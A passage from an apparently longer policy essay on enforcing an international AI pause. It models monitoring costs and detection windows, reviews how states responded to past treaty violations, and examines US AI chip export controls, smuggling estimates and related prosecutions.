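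When both countries pause, the gap between their AI systems stays the same, but their computing capacity keeps growing, so a follower that cheated later would have more chips and catch up sooner. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. A detection system that takes ten months to find cheating might be good enough at first but would be too slow a year later.

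Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for good enough monitoring. Each gets 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from an open race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but only 1 if the other catches it in time and restarts. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 3.2 − 2.2*p*

so *p* has to be at least 32%. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to maintain that chance, and monitoring costs more.

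| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of monitoring | Payoff from cooperating after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile when the last column falls below 1, the payoff from racing. This happens after month 18.9, when the window is about 6.9 months. Other assumptions give different dates:

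| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Matching the leader's safety research makes cooperation less dangerous and therefore more valuable, so both countries are willing to pay for monitoring for longer. If monitoring costs half as much, the model stops applying after month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause, because too little time remains for a country that cheats to catch up before the leader restarts. Month 31.8 is therefore the limit of the model, not the point at which cooperation fails.

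Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so none of these months is a forecast. The dates depend heavily on how dangerous a race is. If governments assumed the 75% chance of catastrophe from Gan's model of three racing labs, the leader would at first be too afraid of a race to restart, even after catching the other country cheating. Monitoring therefore could not deter cheating until safety research had made racing less dangerous, and both countries would cooperate only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If governments assumed a 25% chance, cooperation would last only until month 0.1, because they would gain less by avoiding a race.

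The main example also assumes the follower has very little research capacity of its own, equivalent to 1.7% of the leader's compute. If it had about 7%, the last month of cooperation would move from month 18.9 to month 8. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so neither country would pay for enough monitoring even at the start unless monitoring became cheaper.

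In this model, the window shortens because compute grows, so a cap on chip production would help an agreement last longer. But better training methods could have the same effect as extra chips, and a production cap would not stop them.

A 32% chance of detection may deter a government that weighs the payoffs as Gan does, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would require about six times as much monitoring. This would cost each country 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating.

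## Whether states would act against those who break the rules

A government that expects to be caught may still cheat if it thinks nobody will respond. In Gan's example of a pause between two countries, complying was the better choice if the chance of being caught in time was at least 32%. That assumed the other country would always respond by restarting its own programme. If it responded only half the time, inspectors would have to catch about 64% of cheating in time. If it responded 30% of the time, cheating would be the better choice even if inspectors caught every case.

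Earlier treaties on weapons and pollution give some idea of what states do when they catch a violator.

| Case | Forbidden activity | How it came to light | What others did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Secret nuclear weapons programme | Inspections after the 1991 Gulf War | Dismantled it and kept sanctions in place | Programme ended, but a false suspicion led to war in 2003 |
| North Korea | Undeclared plutonium, later a bomb | Inspectors' samples in 1992 | Offered aid, then imposed sanctions | First nuclear test in 2006 |
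| Iran | Undeclared nuclear work | Exiles in 2002, Western intelligence in 2009 | Sanctions, a deal, then air strikes | Heavy damage, and uranium that inspectors cannot account for |
| Soviet Union | Biological weapons | An accident in 1979, a defector in 1989 | Protested | Programme continued until the Soviet Union collapsed |
| Syria | Chemical attacks | Victims and laboratory samples | Threatened force, later launched limited strikes | Most declared weapons destroyed, but attacks continued |
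| Factories in China | Making CFC-11, which damages the ozone layer | Air measurements published in 2018 | Pressed China, which cracked down | Emissions fell within about two years |
| Russia | Refusing nuclear inspections | Russia refused openly | The United States withheld its own data | Treaty expired in 2026 |

Something went wrong in all of these cases, so they make treaties look weaker than they are. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but today there are nine. Nobody knows how many governments decided against building a bomb because they expected to be caught and punished.

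### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear weapons to all its members except the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the others, and its board can report a violator to the UN Security Council. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site but missed a bomb programme that was partly based there. They learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost a war and had to let them look almost anywhere.

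Inspectors found evidence that North Korea was breaking the rules, but other states failed to stop it from building nuclear weapons. The inspectors' samples showed in 1992 that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it admitted. The United States considered bombing its reactor in 1994, but North Korean artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul. Instead, the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel and new reactors. That deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, as Finke notes, but North Korea has still built an arsenal of perhaps 50 warheads.

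Iran's case shows that states can be slow to respond to a violation, and that an enforcing state may itself abandon an agreement. An exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant in 2002, but the IAEA's board didn't report Iran to the Security Council until 2006. A 2015 deal limited Iran's enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors were still confirming that Iran complied. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

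The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it while expanding a secret biological weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. The United States complained, but the convention's only formal remedy was an appeal to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Even after a senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, the American and British governments raised it mostly in private because they did not want to undermine Mikhail Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

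Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when its forces killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia then helped arrange for Syria to join the convention and give up its weapons. Inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, more than bombing could plausibly have destroyed safely. But Syria had hidden part of its stock. It used sarin again in 2017, and Russia blocked the renewal of the UN team that identified who was responsible. Missile strikes by the United States and its allies in 2017 and 2018 punished particular attacks but did not end the programme. Inspectors got proper access only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

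New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is the closest precedent for an agreement between two great powers. Each side could deploy 1,550 warheads and inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and it suspended its participation in February 2023 because of American support for Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own data but was unwilling to do anything stronger. Russia seems to have stayed close to the warhead limit anyway, probably because a build-up would have been expensive and the United States could have matched it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement.

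### Force against weapons programmes

States have bombed suspected nuclear sites several times, with mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who has studied Iraqi sources, argues that the attack turned a tentative project into a much larger, secret one. Israel also destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria does not appear to have rebuilt it.

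In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities and killed several of its scientists, a day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The United States then bombed three sites, including an enrichment plant built inside a mountain. Both countries attacked again, on a larger scale, in 2026. The strikes wrecked much of the equipment that inspectors knew about. But Iran no longer cooperated fully after the first attacks, and the inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. An attack on an AI project could also cause inspectors to lose track of the model, because copies of a model are far easier to hide than uranium.

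The most harmful mistake was the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States and Britain went to war over weapons that Iraq no longer had, and well over 100,000 people died. Inspectors in the country at the time had found no active programme. Strong enforcement is therefore dangerous if governments can ignore the inspectors.

None of the countries attacked over these weapons had nuclear weapons. No state bombed the Soviet Union over anthrax, Russia over New START, or North Korea over its nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft agreement allows force as a last resort, and MAIM depends on the threat of sabotage. Judging by this record, both threats would probably be much more credible against a small state than against the United States or China.

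### Agreements that enforce themselves

The economist Scott Barrett starts his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft* from the fact that there is no world government to make states keep their promises. A treaty therefore has to enforce itself, which means that no member can gain by leaving and the others want to carry out any punishment they threaten.

A simple version of Barrett's model shows how hard this is. Suppose there are ten countries, and cutting pollution costs a country 3.5 but gives all ten a benefit of 1 each. If all ten cut, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. A country that leaves the treaty gets 9, because the other nine still do better by continuing to cut than by giving up. So countries keep leaving until only four members remain, each getting 0.5. If one more left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would get nothing.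 The threat to abandon the treaty is therefore believable only once the treaty is too small to achieve much.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, avoided this by barring members from trading those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Suppose each country in the example loses 0.5 for every country it can no longer trade with. Without counting trade, joining leaves a country 2.5 worse off, because it spends 3.5 and gains 1. If eight of the other nine have joined, joining gains it trade with eight countries and loses it trade with one, a net gain of 3.5, so it joins. If only five have joined, the net gain from trade is just 0.5, so it stays out. The trade restriction therefore makes the remaining countries want to join once enough others have.

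To make sure the treaty started with enough members, the negotiators had it take effect only when at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Members also had a selfish reason to enforce the trade ban, since without it factories might have moved to countries outside the treaty. Rich countries paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Eventually every country joined.

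The protocol worked even against powerful violators. In the mid-1990s Russia said it could not meet the deadline for ending production. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals and helped pay to close its factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000. When scientists later traced much of a rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, China's government closed illegal producers even though nobody had imposed sanctions. It apparently had little to gain by protecting a few foam manufacturers and could blame them for the violation.

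### What is different about AI

Limits on CFCs are a poor guide to whether states would enforce limits on AI, because CFCs had affordable substitutes and some of the companies that made them expected to profit from the replacements. No substitute exists for a more capable general-purpose AI. Governments that enforced a limit would hurt their own largest companies, their stock markets and perhaps their armed forces. Nuclear weapons are also a poor guide because, unlike AI, they were not sold to civilian customers such as hospitals and banks.

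Private companies do most frontier development, which could make enforcement easier or harder. A government can fine a company, search its offices or arrest its executives without threatening another country. China could treat an illegal AI laboratory as an ordinary criminal matter and close it, as it closed the CFC-11 producers. But a government that wanted to cheat could use a company as cover and deny all knowledge, much as the Soviet Union used a supposedly civilian organisation.

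The main reason for optimism is that chip production is concentrated in a few countries. A coalition including the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could keep most other countries from building frontier AI by refusing to sell to them. This would work much like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, with the added advantage that outsiders could not easily make chips themselves. It would be less effective against China, which is building its own chip industry, and would not work against the United States, which would have to lead the coalition.

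The most likely serious violators are also the most powerful states. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and Security Council vetoes. If one cheated, the practical punishment would be for the other to resume its own development. In Barrett's terms, that threat is credible if racing is better for a state than holding back alone. But, as in Gan's model, a government that feared a race enough might not carry it out. Finke assumes that neither power could physically stop the other, and expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation did little to restrain the Soviet Union, though it may matter more to a country whose economy depends on trade.

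### American chip controls

Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. This policy is a useful test of whether a government can find missing chips, punish those responsible, and keep giving up the sales. But China never agreed to it, so a Chinese company that buys a smuggled chip is not breaking a promise its government made.

The US export rules of October 2022 required a licence, normally refused, to sell China chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections. In October 2023 the US government closed that gap by dropping the connection-speed test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less computing power but plenty of memory, making it poor for training models but quite good for running them.

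The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 Trump went further and permitted sales of the H200, which has as much computing power as an H100 and more memory. A January 2026 rule replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case decisions for chips up to the H200's level, while Nvidia's newest chips stayed off limits.

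Better policing could deal with buyers who evade the rules, but it would not stop the government from relaxing them.

### How many chips buyers have smuggled

CNAS (2025) used a model that extrapolated from known cases to estimate how many chips were smuggled in 2024. The estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Smuggled chips made up an estimated 1% to 40% of the training capacity that China acquired that year, and about 10% at the median.

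Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s were smuggled to China through the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing capacity. Its 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting pointed to diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s, but much smuggling goes undetected. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's capacity higher, at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's median would be nearer a quarter of that total.

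Trade records offer some evidence of chip smuggling to China. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 H100 chips at their 2025 price of about $31,000 each. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

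The export controls may have worked even if the high estimates are right. ChinaTalk's total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to the leading chip designers, and China would presumably have bought far more if it could. Export controls can succeed by slowing a rival, but a treaty would need to be much tighter because a single hidden cluster could be enough to break a limit like MIRI's.

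### How fast the government responded

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send China billions of dollars' worth of servers containing restricted chips. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes false documents, a company acting as a go-between, and dummy servers set up to fool inspectors who came to count the real ones. Under any agreement that relies on counting chips, inspectors would therefore have to check that each machine is present, works, and contains the right chips.

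In a separate case, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company accused of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). By mid-November the government had charged 17 people in six investigations. These prosecutions show that the United States will act against smugglers, including American ones, but they came after many of the chips had already been shipped.

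The best-documented delay concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that was one of Nvidia's larger customers. The Justice Department's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

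The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, until November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection. American companies need a licence to sell to anyone on the list, and officials usually refuse. Four other departments had wanted the listing for months. Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "commerce has the pen". Meanwhile, Megaspeed had imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). The imports alone do not show that those chips reached China.

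The reasons for the delay are disputed. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department's inquiry stalled after a lawyer for Nvidia contacted the department (Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026)). The two departments say this was an ordinary handover to criminal investigators. Building a criminal case takes time, and a public blacklisting can warn the suspects. But a response 17 months after an inspection would come too late at any point during the pause in Gan's main example.

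On 8 December 2026 prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the March case. A new indictment charges a Chinese citizen with arranging shipments for Megaspeed and its customers, some of whom had ties to the Chinese military, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Two of the three defendants are fugitives and the third is awaiting trial, so no court has yet tested the charges. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of taking part. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that diversion is hard to control because it probably happens at the level of a "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026)).

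### How many chips the government has allowed

Legal chip sales to China could eventually exceed smuggling. Under the January 2026 rule, exports of a chip to China cannot exceed half the amount sold to American customers. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could permit up to a million chips. Sellers must show that the exports will not leave American customers short, Chinese buyers must screen their users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

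Companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the US government approved more than 879,000 of them, according to records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Some of the buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) dates the approvals to December 2025 through May 2026. In those six months, the government approved more chips than the median estimate of all chips smuggled through the end of 2025.

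Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. The records, dated May, mark the sales as "Approved, not shipped". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress of "minimal exports" of H200s so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). ByteDance and Tencent received the first approved deliveries in August, but China was issuing import licences case by case, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. So far, smuggling has probably given China many more advanced chips than the relaxed rules have, partly because China itself has held back legal imports.

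### The case for selling, and other motives

Supporters of the sales argue that if Chinese companies cannot buy AI chips from Nvidia, they will buy them from Huawei, which can use the money to make better chips. Chinese developers will then write their software for Huawei's chips, and other countries may follow. Selling China an older American chip keeps its companies dependent on American technology, takes customers from Huawei and helps pay for Nvidia's research, while the best chips stay with the United States and its allies. Kessler said in January that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security". Legal sales also involve screening and testing, which smuggling avoids.

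China's reluctance to import H200s fits part of this argument, since it suggests that China also sees dependence on Nvidia as a weakness. But that reluctance makes the policy less likely to work. If China lets in only enough chips to cover shortages until its own industry catches up, the sales will help its developers without making them dependent.

The disagreement depends largely on whether American chips would replace Chinese ones or add to them. Sellers applied to supply 3.4 million chips, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of China's entire capacity. This suggests that Chinese factories cannot meet demand, although sellers may have asked for more than they expected to get. If Chinese factories do fall short, most of the H200s would be additions. Delivering all 879,000 approved chips would increase China's capacity, as estimated by ChinaTalk, by about 30%.

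Money is another possible explanation. The government takes a 25% charge on H200 sales, though *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* questions its legal basis. At $31,000 a chip, 879,000 chips would bring in about $27 billion, and the government would get almost $7 billion of that. This is just over 0.1% of federal revenue, so the Treasury's share is unlikely to have driven the decision. The other $20 billion or so would go to the chip companies, which had a much stronger reason to lobby for the change. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster. That would show that the department wanted the sales to go ahead, but it would not explain the department's reasons.

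Trade bargaining explains some decisions better. During the trade dispute of 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that July that the return of the H20 was part of a deal over those magnets. In November, the United States suspended for a year a rule that had extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths in return. The H200 decision is less clearly linked to trade bargaining. It came a few weeks after that truce, but no published deal included it, and Trump presented it as good for American jobs and taxpayers. The administration has also moved to tighten some rules, including those on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

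An AI treaty would face the same pressures. A violator could threaten to cut off magnet supplies to a government that had promised to deny it chips, while that government's own companies pointed to billions in lost sales. But unlike the present controls, a treaty would give members restraint from their rivals in return for the sales they gave up. The United States now bears the cost alone and can relax the rules without breaking a promise to another country.

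### Tracking chips after they are sold

Congress is considering a more direct remedy for smuggling, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to check whether they have been diverted. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

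The bill may be weaker than it sounds. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger with no legal training notes that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods. One is a "periodic" inspection, which a smuggler could prepare for if the dates were predictable. The department would have up to a year to bring in the first requirements.

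In November, negotiators were still discussing whether to include the act in the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December. Even a strong version would mostly help with future exports, since chips already in China would not start reporting their location. The Commerce Department would also still decide what to do about a missing chip.
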